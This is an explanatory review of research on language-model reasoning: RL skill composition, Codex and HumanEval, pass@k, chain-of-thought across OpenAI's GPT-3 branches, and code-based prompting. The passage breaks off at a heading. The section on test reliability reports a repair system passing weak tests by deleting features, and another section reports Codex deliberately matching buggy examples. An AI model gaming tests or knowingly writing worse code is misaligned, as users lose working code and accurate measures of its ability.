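In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) compared the methods a model used before and after reinforcement learning. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model chains of arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols for the numbers. Some problems asked for the result, which is easiest to find by working forwards, and others asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. They first gave the model worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on longer problems. No new method appeared. Models that had seen only one method levelled off at 50% to 60%, while those that had seen both reached at least 95%, mainly because they learned which method suited which problem.

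Other experiments also show that reinforcement learning can improve and combine existing skills, although how easily it does so varies. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to combine given numbers into a target value, and the models also learned to build kinds of expression that had not occurred in training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a model trained to write simulations of bouncing objects could combine skills it had learned separately. On the mathematics problems in *OMEGA* (2025), models mostly failed to combine skills in this way. In the last two studies, success stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different approach.

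The training procedure helps explain this limit. It reinforces attempts that score better than the model's other attempts at the same problem, so if every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by first training models on a few solutions from a teacher model to problems at the edge of their ability. Average pass@256 was then 9.8 points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points lower. The teacher's solutions added outside information, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the gain. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and longer training of much larger models could give different results.

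### What this means for causal reasoning

None of these studies tested causal reasoning separately, and the older evidence that instruction tuning affects it is thin. In Wei and colleagues' work on FLAN, instruction tuning hardly changed the score on COPA, but the base model already scored 90%, which left little room for improvement. Accuracy on Davis and Marcus's everyday prompts showed no clear gain either, and that comparison also involved a different base model. The 14-billion-parameter model that did well was trained directly on causal problems, so its results reflect targeted training rather than general instruction tuning.

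There is no direct evidence that instruction tuning made causal reasoning worse, although it lowered scores on some other reasoning tests. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on DROP, and code-davinci-002 outscored the models tuned from it on some tasks. Lin and colleagues cite a larger drop, in which a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score on a collection of hard reasoning problems fell from 36.9 to 2.8 after tuning on a large set of instructions. A drop that large after brief training more likely reflects a change in how the model answered than a loss of reasoning ability.

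A proper test would compare a base model with its own tuned version on problems like the wine casks, using the best available prompt for each. Pass@k would be unreliable for yes-or-no questions, because random guessing would get 99.6% of them right at least once in eight attempts. Researchers would have to ask for numerical estimates or check the reasoning behind each answer.

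## What could the models do once they were trained on code?

GPT-3 could write simple programs from a description, although OpenAI had not set out to teach it programming. The company's researchers expected a GPT model trained on a large amount of code to do much better. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting model, Codex. A separate version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types.

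### How OpenAI made Codex

In May 2020 the researchers collected 179 gigabytes of unique Python files from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 gigabytes. They then trained GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters further on 100 billion tokens of this code. The models were still trained to predict the next token, so Codex was a base model like davinci.

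Indentation is part of Python's syntax, so Python programs contain many runs of spaces, which GPT-3's tokenizer handled inefficiently. Adding special tokens for these runs reduced the number of tokens needed to represent code by about 30%.

Chen and colleagues had expected GPT-3's knowledge of English to help, since people would describe the programs they wanted in English. To their surprise, models that started from GPT-3 performed no better than models trained on code from scratch, though they reached that level faster. The researchers suggested that this was because the code dataset was so large. But *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Code Llama's developers later found that, for a given training budget, starting from a general language model worked better than training on code alone.

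Training Codex took about as much computation as training the 12-billion-parameter GPT-3 model it started from. Code training on this scale could therefore teach a model much that was new, more than InstructGPT's much shorter reinforcement learning could.

### Problems with hidden tests

The researchers measured the result with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones. For example, more than ten public projects held solutions to problems from the contest website Codeforces.

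Each prompt gives the first line of a Python function, which names the function and its inputs, and a docstring, which describes what the function should do and often includes an example or two. The model writes the rest of the function. A program then runs it on tests that are not in the prompt, an average of 7.7 per problem, and the function has to pass all of them. Because generated code can be faulty or even harmful, the researchers ran it in an isolated environment.

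One problem was to sum the odd numbers in even positions of a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, because Python counts positions from 0, which puts the 5 and the 7 in even positions. The largest Codex model solved it in 17% of its attempts. The model succeeded 90% of the time at adding 1 to every number in a list, but only 0.5% of the time at undoing a function that rearranges letters in groups of three.

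### Why tests are a firmer measure than opinions

Code written by Codex could look right and still be wrong. In one attempt at recognising prime numbers, Codex wrote a function that tried every possible divisor from 2 upwards and returned "true" if none divided the number evenly. This works for 7 and for 15, but it classifies 1 as prime. A reader could easily miss the error, but a single test with the number 1 reveals it.

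Researchers had often graded generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution. That method can give a high score to the faulty prime-number function, which differs from a correct one by about a line, and a low score to a correct program that takes a different approach. When Chen and colleagues scored Codex's programs with BLEU, a common measure of textual similarity, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped considerably.

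Good style often swayed the human raters in the studies of instruction tuning, but it has no effect on whether a program passes its tests. Running tests also takes little work. By contrast, when the researchers trained another version of Codex to write docstrings for existing code, they had no automatic way to check the docstrings and graded 1,640 of them by hand.

Tests measure only what they cover, and *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) warns that such scores depend heavily on the quality of the tests. Chen and colleagues cite an older program-repair system that produced most of its passing fixes by deleting the failing features, which weak tests did not catch. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives flawed tests and leaked answers as OpenAI's reasons for no longer reporting scores on this widely used set of real software bugs. OpenAI's audit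 of 138 problems found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%, as Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues report in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026).

### Estimating success within k attempts

Chen and colleagues reported pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts. To estimate it for values of k up to 100, they generated n = 200 programs per problem and counted the number c that passed the tests. Generating only k programs per problem and checking whether any of them worked would have made the result depend heavily on luck.

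Suppose someone picks k of the n programs at random. There are C(n, k) possible picks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A pick fails only if all k programs come from the n − c incorrect ones, which can happen in C(n − c, k) ways. The chance that the pick includes at least one correct program is therefore

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and pass@k is the average of this number over all the problems.

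If two of the five programs written for a problem are correct, there are C(5, 2) = 10 ways to pick two programs. Three of the programs are wrong, so C(3, 2) = 3 of those pairs contain no correct program, and the estimated chance of picking at least one correct program is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

The estimate based on picks is unbiased. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the programs in any particular group of k all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the average share of failing groups is also (1 − p)^k. Putting the observed success rate of 2/5 into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. This method's estimates are too low on average, because it amounts to drawing with replacement and could count the same failed program twice.

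The best sampling temperature depends on k, the number of attempts at each problem. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when there are many of them because only one has to work.

### Scores on HumanEval

The table compares Codex with a GPT-3 model and with GPT-Neo and GPT-J, two openly available models whose training text was 8% code from GitHub. Codex-S is Codex tuned further on correct solutions.

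| Model | Parameters | One sample | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (small version) | 12 billion | 0% | – |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S | 12 billion | 37.7% | 77.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly lower figures for GPT-J with one sample (11.4%) and for Codex with 100 samples (70.2%). The paper has no 100-sample score for the 12-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, but GPT models about the size of GPT-Neo scored near zero even with 100 samples.

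Comparing GPT-3 with the largest Codex is a fairly clean test of code training because the two models have the same design and size. However, davinci, the full GPT-3, has almost 15 times as many parameters as the GPT-3 model in this comparison, so the 0% does not show what davinci could do. The results for GPT-Neo and GPT-J show that even a modest share of code in the training text makes a difference. A much larger share helped more, since a Codex model one twentieth the size of GPT-J did slightly better.

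Codex was also uneven across problems. Even with 100 attempts at each, it failed on more than a quarter of them. If it had a 28.8% chance of solving every problem on each attempt, 100 attempts would have been enough to solve practically all of them, so it must have had almost no chance on some problems and a good chance on others.

A user without the tests needs another way to choose among the 100 programs. Choosing the one whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under Codex-S solved 44.5% of the problems, compared with 37.7% for a single attempt and 77.5% when the tests were used to choose.

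OpenAI's models soon improved on these scores. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists code-davinci-002, the base model for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, at 47.0% with one sample and 92.1% with 100 samples.

### Further tuning on correct solutions

Files on GitHub include settings, stored data and parts of large programs, which have little in common with a short function written to match a description. Chen and colleagues suspected that this mismatch was limiting Codex's performance, so they collected training problems that resembled HumanEval. About 10,000 came from websites for programming contests and interview practice. For another 40,000, they recorded the inputs and outputs of functions in open-source projects while the projects' own tests were running, and turned these records into new tests.

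Some of the problems were too vague to solve or had unreliable tests. To filter these out, the researchers had Codex attempt each problem 100 times and discarded any problem for which no attempt passed. They then trained Codex to predict the correct solutions, using less than a tenth as many tokens as the main code training.

Across all model sizes, this tuning raised the score by an average of 6.5 percentage points for one attempt and 15.1 points for 100 attempts. The tuning seems to have enabled Codex to solve more problems within 100 attempts, because greater consistency on problems it could already solve should have changed the 100-attempt score little.

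HumanEval's problems were about as hard as easy interview questions. On APPS, a collection of harder problems that require complete programs, the largest Codex solved 4.1% of the introductory problems and 0.02% of the competition problems with one attempt. Each APPS problem description includes three worked examples. When the researchers generated 1,000 programs per problem, kept those that got the three examples right and submitted one of them, the scores rose to 22.8% and 3.0%.

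### Chained instructions and mixed-up variables

Codex had trained on hundreds of millions of lines of code, far more than a programmer sees in a career, but Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had taken one introductory course to solve more of HumanEval than Codex did.

Chen and colleagues tested Codex on longer instructions by combining simple text operations from a set of 13, such as converting text to lowercase or removing every third character. Each operation takes one line of code. Each one added to the description cut the success rate by a factor of roughly two to three. At a factor of two, a model that handles two operations 40% of the time would handle six only 2.5% of the time. They pointed out that a person who can program a chain of two such operations should be able to program a chain of any length. GPT-3's arithmetic similarly became less accurate as the numbers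 got longer.

Codex also attached operations to the wrong variables, or forgot them. One prompt asked for a function that adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of x, y, z and w. Codex changed y and x correctly, but left w as it was and returned only z times w. With x = 5, y = 1, z = 2 and w = 6, the function should return 1 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, but Codex's version returns 12. Codex was more likely to make such mistakes when a description contained many operations and variables. These mistakes matter for causal reasoning too, because following a program requires keeping track of what each step changes.

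### Buggy prompts

Chen and colleagues also tested whether errors in a prompt made Codex write worse code. For 30 of the HumanEval problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. They then put three solved problems before a new one, with the three solutions either all correct or all buggy.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy solutions than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Its results after correct solutions show that it could have done better on the same problems, so Chen and colleagues called this a failure of alignment, meaning that the model was able to do what the user wanted but did something else.

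The researchers thought it unlikely that the buggy prompts were unusual enough to confuse the model, because GitHub is full of code with ordinary mistakes. Their own explanation also fits how a base model works. In a file with three careless functions, a fourth is a likely continuation, just as more exercises were a likely continuation of the request to explain the moon landing. A larger model is better at picking up such patterns, so scaling up probably would not remove the problem.

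### Coding ability in late 2026

Current models can make changes across whole software projects. Vrdoljak and colleagues gave seven models 100 requests from experienced engineers, chosen to be hard for current models. The median request was 148 words long, and the engineers' own solutions took a median of 471 lines. With partial credit for incomplete work, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. The research organisation METR rates models by their time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model is expected to complete at a given success rate, such as 50%. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. Models do much worse when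 they have to find out what is wanted. SWE-CoWork simulates a software company where 26 colleagues hold scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. The two leading models passed about 63% of its tests for the requested changes but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments (Faisal, *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, 2026).

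## Which training made step-by-step reasoning work?

In 2022 researchers found that large language models solved many more mathematics problems if they wrote out the intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's models differed greatly in how much this helped. The best of them was code-davinci-002, a base model that OpenAI had trained on text and code, so code training became the favourite explanation. However, OpenAI had changed several other things at the same time, and the original GPT-3 could already make some use of written steps.

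### Two branches of one family

OpenAI's GPT-3 models belong to two branches, each with its own base model. Fu, Peng and Khot reconstructed this history from OpenAI's papers and documentation in their December 2022 essay *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*

| Model | Made from | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | – | None |
| davinci-instruct-beta | davinci | Supervised instruction tuning |
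| text-davinci-001 | davinci | Supervised instruction tuning |
| code-davinci-002 | Not published | See below |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | Supervised tuning on people's demonstrations and on model outputs that people had selected |
| text-davinci-003 | code-davinci-002 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback |
| ChatGPT | code-davinci-002 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback, on conversations |

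Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model, came from the older branch, and OpenAI later offered a version of it as code-cushman-001. Ye and colleagues (2023) call davinci and text-davinci-001 "GPT-3 series" models and those from code-davinci-002 onwards "GPT-3.5 series" models. Fu and colleagues treat code-davinci-002 as the base of the newer branch, but they thought it very likely that OpenAI had tuned it on instructions. If so, the newer branch started from a model that already combined code training with instruction tuning.

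The names text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 suggest two versions of one model, and outsiders at first assumed they were. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, said the models differed in their tuning data, which ran to October 2019 for text-davinci-001 and to June 2021 for text-davinci-002. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, labelled text-davinci-002 "GPT-3 175B" and presumed that it was the InstructGPT model of that size. Neither paper mentioned that text-davinci-002 came from a base model trained on code. Readers who take the "GPT-3 175B" label literally will attribute its scores to the original GPT-3 of 2020.

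### A word problem in steps

Wei and colleagues used a method called chain-of-thought prompting, which adds the working to the solved examples in a few-shot prompt. Ordinarily, these examples give only the final answer. They illustrated the method with a problem in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After an ordinary few-shot prompt, the model answered 27. The chain-of-thought prompt included an example explaining that Roger has 5 tennis balls, that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 more, and that 5 + 6 = 11. After this prompt, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

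Writing out the steps lets the model do more computation before it answers. A transformer does a fixed amount of work for each token, so a model that answers at once has to finish both the subtraction and the addition before it produces the first token of its answer. Writing thirty tokens of steps first adds thirty more passes through the network. The steps also record intermediate results. Once the 3 is in the text, self-attention can use it like any other token, and the model only has to add 6.

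Wei and colleagues tried to separate these effects with LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it solved 6.5% when it answered directly and 14.3% when it wrote out steps first. It solved 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, and 6.1% when it gave the steps only after the answer. To help, the steps therefore have to contain something useful and come before the answer. The result with dots is weaker evidence about whether extra computation alone helps, because LaMDA had presumably never learned to calculate while writing dots.

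Kojima and colleagues showed that the examples were not essential. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then asked for the answer in a second prompt. On MultiArith, a set of 600 fairly easy multi-step problems, this raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%. The exact phrase mattered a great deal, since "Let's think" alone gave 57.5% and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%.

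### How much each model gained

The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model answered correctly when the prompt included solved examples. The figures for text-davinci-001 come from *If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand* (2024), a survey of code training, and the others come from Wei and colleagues.

| Model | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 6.4 | 12.4 |
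| LaMDA (137 billion parameters) | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| text-davinci-002 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM (540 billion parameters) | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | 19.7 | 63.1 |

The original davinci is missing from these results, but Kojima and colleagues tested it on MultiArith.

| Model | No examples | Examples with answers only | "Let's think step by step" | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 3.3 | 8.1 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
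| text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 47.8 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 33.7 | 78.7 | 93.0 |

Written steps multiplied davinci's score by more than five, although OpenAI had given it neither instruction tuning nor deliberate training on code. LaMDA's score rose by a similar factor in the tests by Wei and colleagues, from 7.6% to 44.9%. The original GPT-3 could therefore already benefit from written steps, though the later models did so much more reliably.

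As with GPT-3's arithmetic, scoring only the final answer exaggerates the gap between models. If every MultiArith problem took two steps and any mistake made the final answer wrong, davinci would score its 44.3% by getting each step right 67% of the time, and text-davinci-002 would score its 93.0% by getting each step right 96% of the time.

The results also separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of the new base model. On the older branch, instruction tuning raised the score with "Let's think step by step" from 19.0% to 47.8% but lowered the score with worked examples from 44.3% to 36.8%. On the newer branch, text-davinci-002 also did worse on GSM8K with worked examples than code-davinci-002, the model it came from. Instruction tuning apparently made models better at producing steps on request but somewhat worse at imitating steps from a prompt, so it can't be the main source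 of the large gains with worked examples.

The model also had to be large. When a GPT model that Wei and colleagues listed at 6.7 billion parameters wrote out its steps, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 4.0% to 2.4%, because small models wrote steps that were fluent but illogical. GPT-J, a small open model trained partly on code, did no better on MultiArith when prompted with "Let's think step by step", so a modest share of code was evidently not enough in a model that small.

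The benefits were also much smaller outside mathematics and puzzles. On a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, written steps lowered text-davinci-002's score from 79.5% to 73.5% and code-davinci-002's from 82.3% to 77.9%. In one answer from the tests by Kojima and colleagues, text-davinci-002 reasoned that a well-used toy car is likely to be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house. It then chose "house", but the expected answer was "child's room".

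Neither paper tested causal reasoning as such. The nearest task in the study by Kojima and colleagues was to track which side of a coin faces up after four people in turn either flip it or leave it alone. When the prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning both ended with "The answer is", text-davinci-002's accuracy was 53.8% without it, close to guessing, and 87.8% with it. The task requires keeping track of what each action changes, but the rule is stated and there is only one object to follow.

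### The argument for code

Fu and colleagues argued that step-by-step reasoning was "likely to be a magical side product of training on code". Because text-davinci-001 had instruction tuning but did badly with written steps, they saw code as the most likely cause. PaLM, whose training data was about 5% code, could also reason in steps. Models trained on code, including the 12-billion-parameter code-cushman-001, had done well on reasoning in a large evaluation by other researchers. Given elaborate worked examples, code-davinci-002 had the best results on GSM8K at the time.

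They also compared the amounts of data. OpenAI's instruction tuning used about 77,000 examples, which they considered far too few to create a new ability, so it probably brought out abilities the model already had. By contrast, Codex was trained on 159 gigabytes of code, about 28% of the size of GPT-3's filtered text, which is enough to teach a model a lot.

Training on code is another plausible source of step-by-step reasoning, because a program solves a task one step at a time, and a large program splits its task into smaller ones. Peter Liu, a researcher at Google, suggested to Fu and colleagues that code might also train a model to use distant context. The next word of a sentence usually depends on the few words before it, whereas a line of code may refer to a function defined hundreds of lines earlier.

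Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Fu and colleagues wrote that the initial GPT-3 could not do chain-of-thought reasoning at all, but davinci's results on MultiArith contradict that. They had originally made the same claim about text-davinci-001 and withdrew it after Denny Zhou, one of the researchers behind chain-of-thought prompting, corrected them. The 159-gigabyte figure is for the 2021 Codex, and OpenAI never published how much code went into code-davinci-002.

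Fu and colleagues stressed that they had found only correlations, not hard evidence that code was the cause. Later writers did not always repeat this warning. The survey of code training presents the contrast between text-davinci-001 and its successors as evidence that code was responsible for much of the improvement. Interconnects' *Code*, a newsletter article, more cautiously calls the case circumstantial, and Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) describe it as speculation based on observational comparisons.

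### What else had changed

The two base models differed in much more than code training. GPT-3's web text ended in 2019, while the data for code-davinci-002 ran into 2021. The context window of code-davinci-002 was also four times as long, at 8,192 tokens. A GPT model learns a separate vector for each position in its window, which makes the window hard to lengthen after training. Fu and colleagues therefore thought that code-davinci-002 was probably a new model rather than a continuation of davinci. OpenAI did not publish its size, so it might also have been larger.

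Newer data could have helped by including more worked solutions, or even the test problems. MultiArith dates from 2015, so it might be in either base model's training data. GSM8K came out in October 2021, after the cutoff that Kojima and colleagues give for text-davinci-002's data. If that cutoff is right, direct memorisation of GSM8K does not explain the gain, though similar exercises from other sources might.

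Better or longer training could also explain the improvement. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on certain tasks models do no better than guessing until their pre-training loss falls below a threshold, which is the same for all of these tasks. The pattern also appeared with measures that give partial credit. If this explanation is right, anything that lowers the loss far enough could produce the ability, with or without code. GPT-3 was trained on few tokens for its size by later standards, so its successor had plenty of room to improve. But OpenAI published no loss for code-davinci-002, and losses on different mixtures of text and code are not directly comparable.

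Google's PaLM is the most useful comparison from another company. A version with 62 billion parameters, about a third of davinci's size, scored 9.6% on GSM8K without written steps and 29.9% with them. LaMDA, with more than twice as many parameters, reached only 14.3% with written steps. This fits the idea that code helps, but Google also changed the rest of the training between the two models. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* comes closer to a controlled comparison. It tested two models with 2.6 billion parameters, one trained on text and the other on a mixture of text and code. The model trained with code made better use of reasoning steps supplied in its input, which is an easier task than writing them.

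Another explanation of why steps work does not involve code. According to *Why think step by step?*, they help when the training data consists of overlapping clusters of closely related facts. Suppose many documents discuss A with B, and many others discuss B with C, but none discusses A with C. A model then has no direct evidence on how A relates to C, but it can get from A to C through B, using two inferences it has practised. The paper proves that such intermediate steps reduce bias in a simple case. Ordinary prose also has this local structure, which may be why davinci benefited from written steps without special training.

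Code training is still a plausible cause of part of the improvement between the two branches. It would have given the models a lot of relevant practice, and the models trained on more code mostly did better. But newer data, a larger model or longer training would explain the same results almost as well, and these comparisons can't show how much each factor contributed.

### Leaving the arithmetic to a computer

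A model that can write code does not have to do the arithmetic itself. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a model turn each word problem into a short Python program, which an interpreter then ran to get the answer. Two mistakes text-davinci-002 made in the tests by Kojima and colleagues show what this method can and can't fix.

In one problem, Faye buys 2 country albums and 3 pop albums, each with 6 songs. The model wrote the correct expression, 2 × 6 + 3 × 6, but evaluated it as 24. Python would have returned 30. In the other, Kaleb buys 14 boxes of chocolates with 6 pieces each and gives away 5 boxes. The model calculated 14 × 6 = 84 and then subtracted 5, as if Kaleb had given away 5 pieces. Its arithmetic was right, so Python would have returned the same wrong answer, 79 instead of 54.

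Kojima and colleagues classified all 42 wrong answers that text-davinci-002 gave on MultiArith when prompted with worked examples. About a quarter were calculation errors, and nearly half were other logical mistakes. Wei and colleagues measured the effect of calculation errors by having a program recompute the equations in the written steps. On GSM8K, this raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 46.9% to 49.6% and code-davinci-002's from 63.1% to 65.4%. Most of the remaining failures must therefore have come from setting up the problem wrongly.

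A calculator can also produce a correct answer from bad reasoning. In a problem from Wei and colleagues, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a table tennis game and 25% more in the next 20. When LaMDA had to write only an equation, it wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, which takes 25% of the minutes instead of the points, and then miscalculated the result as 6. A calculator would have returned 9 from the same faulty equation, which is the correct total.

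With Codex, PAL beat PaLM's chain-of-thought result on GSM8K by 15 percentage points, which puts it at about 72%. That is roughly nine points above code-davinci-002 with ordinary written steps, whereas correcting the arithmetic had added only about two. The comparison is rough because the results come from separate papers, but it suggests that programs did more than prevent calculation errors. Writing a program requires naming each quantity and specifying how to compute it, which may lead a model to set up the problem more carefully.

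*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) used a similar method, mostly with Codex, and reported an average gain of around 12% over chain-of-thought prompting across five sets of mathematical word problems and three sets of questions about finance. Both methods need a model that can write working programs, so code training clearly made them more effective. This benefit does not require the model to reason any better in plain language.

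### Running code without reasoning training

In *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) asked whether running code could replace the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. In their method, CodeAdapt, an instruction-tuned model alternates between ordinary language and Python for up to ten turns per problem, and receives the output of its code after each turn.

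The model also gets two worked examples, which it produces itself from five practice problems. It makes six attempts at each problem, and a program scores them. CodeAdapt then tests each of the best attempts as an example while the model tries the other practice problems, and keeps the two that help most, all without changing the model's weights.

The table gives results for DeepSeek V3 and for DeepSeek R1, which its developers made by training V3 further with reinforcement learning.

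| Task | V3 | V3 running code | V3 with CodeAdapt | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collie (writing to strict rules) | 33.3 | 54.9 | 77.9 | 41.0 |
| Correcting typing errors | 50.2 | 64.0 | 80.4 | 48.4 |
| Countdown (number puzzles) | 22.1 | 12.6 | 71.6 | 84.2 |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 51.1 | 54.5 | 78.2 | 86.6 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34.1 | 43.5 | 40.0 | 70.6 |
| Average over all eight tasks | 39.6 | 47.3 | 67.2 | 54.7 |

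CodeAdapt's largest advantage over R1 was on Collie, which involves little arithmetic. A model might have to write four sentences that end in particular words, and a short program can check whether a draft follows the rules so that the model can correct it. R1 stayed far ahead on AIME, where code was much less useful, probably because the hard part is finding an approach.

Running code was only part of the reason V3 improved. With code but without the worked examples, V3 averaged 47.3%, which was below R1, and it did worse on Countdown than it had without code. The examples added almost 20 points to the average. In three of the study's four pairs of models, CodeAdapt had a higher average score than the reasoning model. The exception was Qwen 3, which scored 59.6% with CodeAdapt, against 63.8% for its reasoning version. All of these models are now well behind the leading ones, so the same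 comparison may have a different result today.

### Why nobody can rerun the comparison

A direct test of the code hypothesis would need two versions of the GPT-3.5 base model that differed only in whether their training data included code. Only OpenAI could have made them, and outsiders do not know the size, training data or training length of the model it did make. Fu and colleagues suggested instead comparing code-cushman-001 with two open Google models of similar size, T5 and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-T5. That comparison would have been imperfect because T5 learned by filling in missing text, and it soon became impossible because OpenAI withdrew code-cushman-001 in March 2023.

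OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for davinci and for text-davinci-001, 002 and 003. It lists code-davinci-002 twice, once with that date and once with 23 March 2023. As replacements, OpenAI offered two base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, and an instruction-tuned model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Despite its name, davinci-002 is a different model from the 2020 davinci, so tests on it cannot fill the gaps in the older results.

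OpenAI scheduled these three replacements to close on 28 September 2026. Fine-tuned versions of the two base models, along with a few GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models with names ending in "-completions", were due to close on 23 October. By 18 November, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included any of these models, which is consistent with their having closed on schedule but doesn't confirm it. Wei and colleagues published their prompts and the GPT models' outputs, so researchers can study those answers, but they cannot test the models that produced them on new questions.

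## Does training on code improve reasoning outside programming?

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot retrain the GPT-3.5 base model without the code in its training data, so they have used other methods to test whether code improves reasoning. The first studies compared OpenAI's finished models on tasks written out as programs. Later studies trained smaller models on different amounts of code and mostly found gains in arithmetic and in tasks with highly structured answers, but losses in factual knowledge. They contain very little evidence about causal reasoning.

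### Everyday plans written as Python

Some tests of common sense require a diagram instead of a sentence. In a plan for serving pies, for example, arrows show that someone must let the pies cool and take out plates before putting the pies on them. Researchers usually had language models write such a diagram as a list of arrows, a format that is rare in ordinary text. In *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners*, Madaan, Zhou and colleagues (2022) had models write a short Python program instead, in which each step is an object with links to the steps that follow. Another program converted the Python into a diagram.

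They compared code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002, which they described as a model of natural language. In one test, the prompt listed the steps of a plan in random order, and the model had to supply the arrows between them. The table shows the percentage of each model's arrows that were correct.

| Model | Arrows written as text | Arrows written as Python |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 43.1 | 50.6 |
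| code-davinci-002 | 45.3 | 57.3 |

With the text format, code-davinci-002 was only about two points ahead of text-davinci-002. The Python format helped both models, but it helped code-davinci-002 more. Code-davinci-002 also did better at following a process through its stages, such as water moving from soil to roots to a leaf, scoring 63.0 compared with 58.0 for text-davinci-002. But when the models had to write whole plans, text-davinci-002 more often produced a diagram of exactly the right shape (64% to 53%).

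### Stories with an "if"

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *The Magic of IF*, applied the same idea to causal reasoning. They argued that news reports and stories mostly list events in order and rarely spell out what would have happened otherwise, while programs do this all the time with "if" and "elif" (Python's "else if"). They used two tasks. In the first, a model reads the beginning and end of a story and writes an event that explains the ending. In the second, one event in a story changes, and the model has to rewrite the ending with as few alterations as possible. The prompt for the second task looked like this, with the story shortened and reworded here:

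```
def main():
    premise()
    if hypothesis_1():
        ending_1()
    elif hypothesis_2():
        ending_2()

def premise():
    # Janice is taking birthday cupcakes to the office.
def hypothesis_1():
    # She gets the frosting just right.
def hypothesis_2():
    # She ruins the frosting.
def ending_1():
    # Her colleagues love the cupcakes, and she is happy.
def ending_2():
```

The model has to fill in the last function, for example by writing that the colleagues hate the cupcakes and Janice is embarrassed. The code only shows which ending depends on which event, and running it does nothing useful.

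Liu and colleagues scored the answers with BLEU, which measures similarity to a reference answer. With code prompts, code-davinci-002 scored 13.7 for explaining endings and 66.8 for rewriting them. With ordinary text prompts, text-davinci-002 scored 4.9 and 49.0. People who compared the two models' answers on 100 examples also favoured code-davinci-002. They found its explanations more coherent overall in 40% of cases and text-davinci-002's in 22%, with no preference in the rest. For rewritten endings, the figures were 36.5% and 24%.

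The researchers then altered the code prompt for the explanation task. Replacing the function names with meaningless ones changed the BLEU score little (15.1). Listing the events in sequence without an "if" lowered it to 9.6, and scrambling which event depended on which lowered it to 7.9. So code-davinci-002 did use the structure in the prompt, unlike the GPT-3 model in the wine-cask task. However, the structure also indicated what the model should write. Without meaningful names, the position of the empty function was the main sign that it should contain the cause of the ending. With the scrambled prompt, the model may just have written the wrong kind of event.

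### What the two comparisons measured

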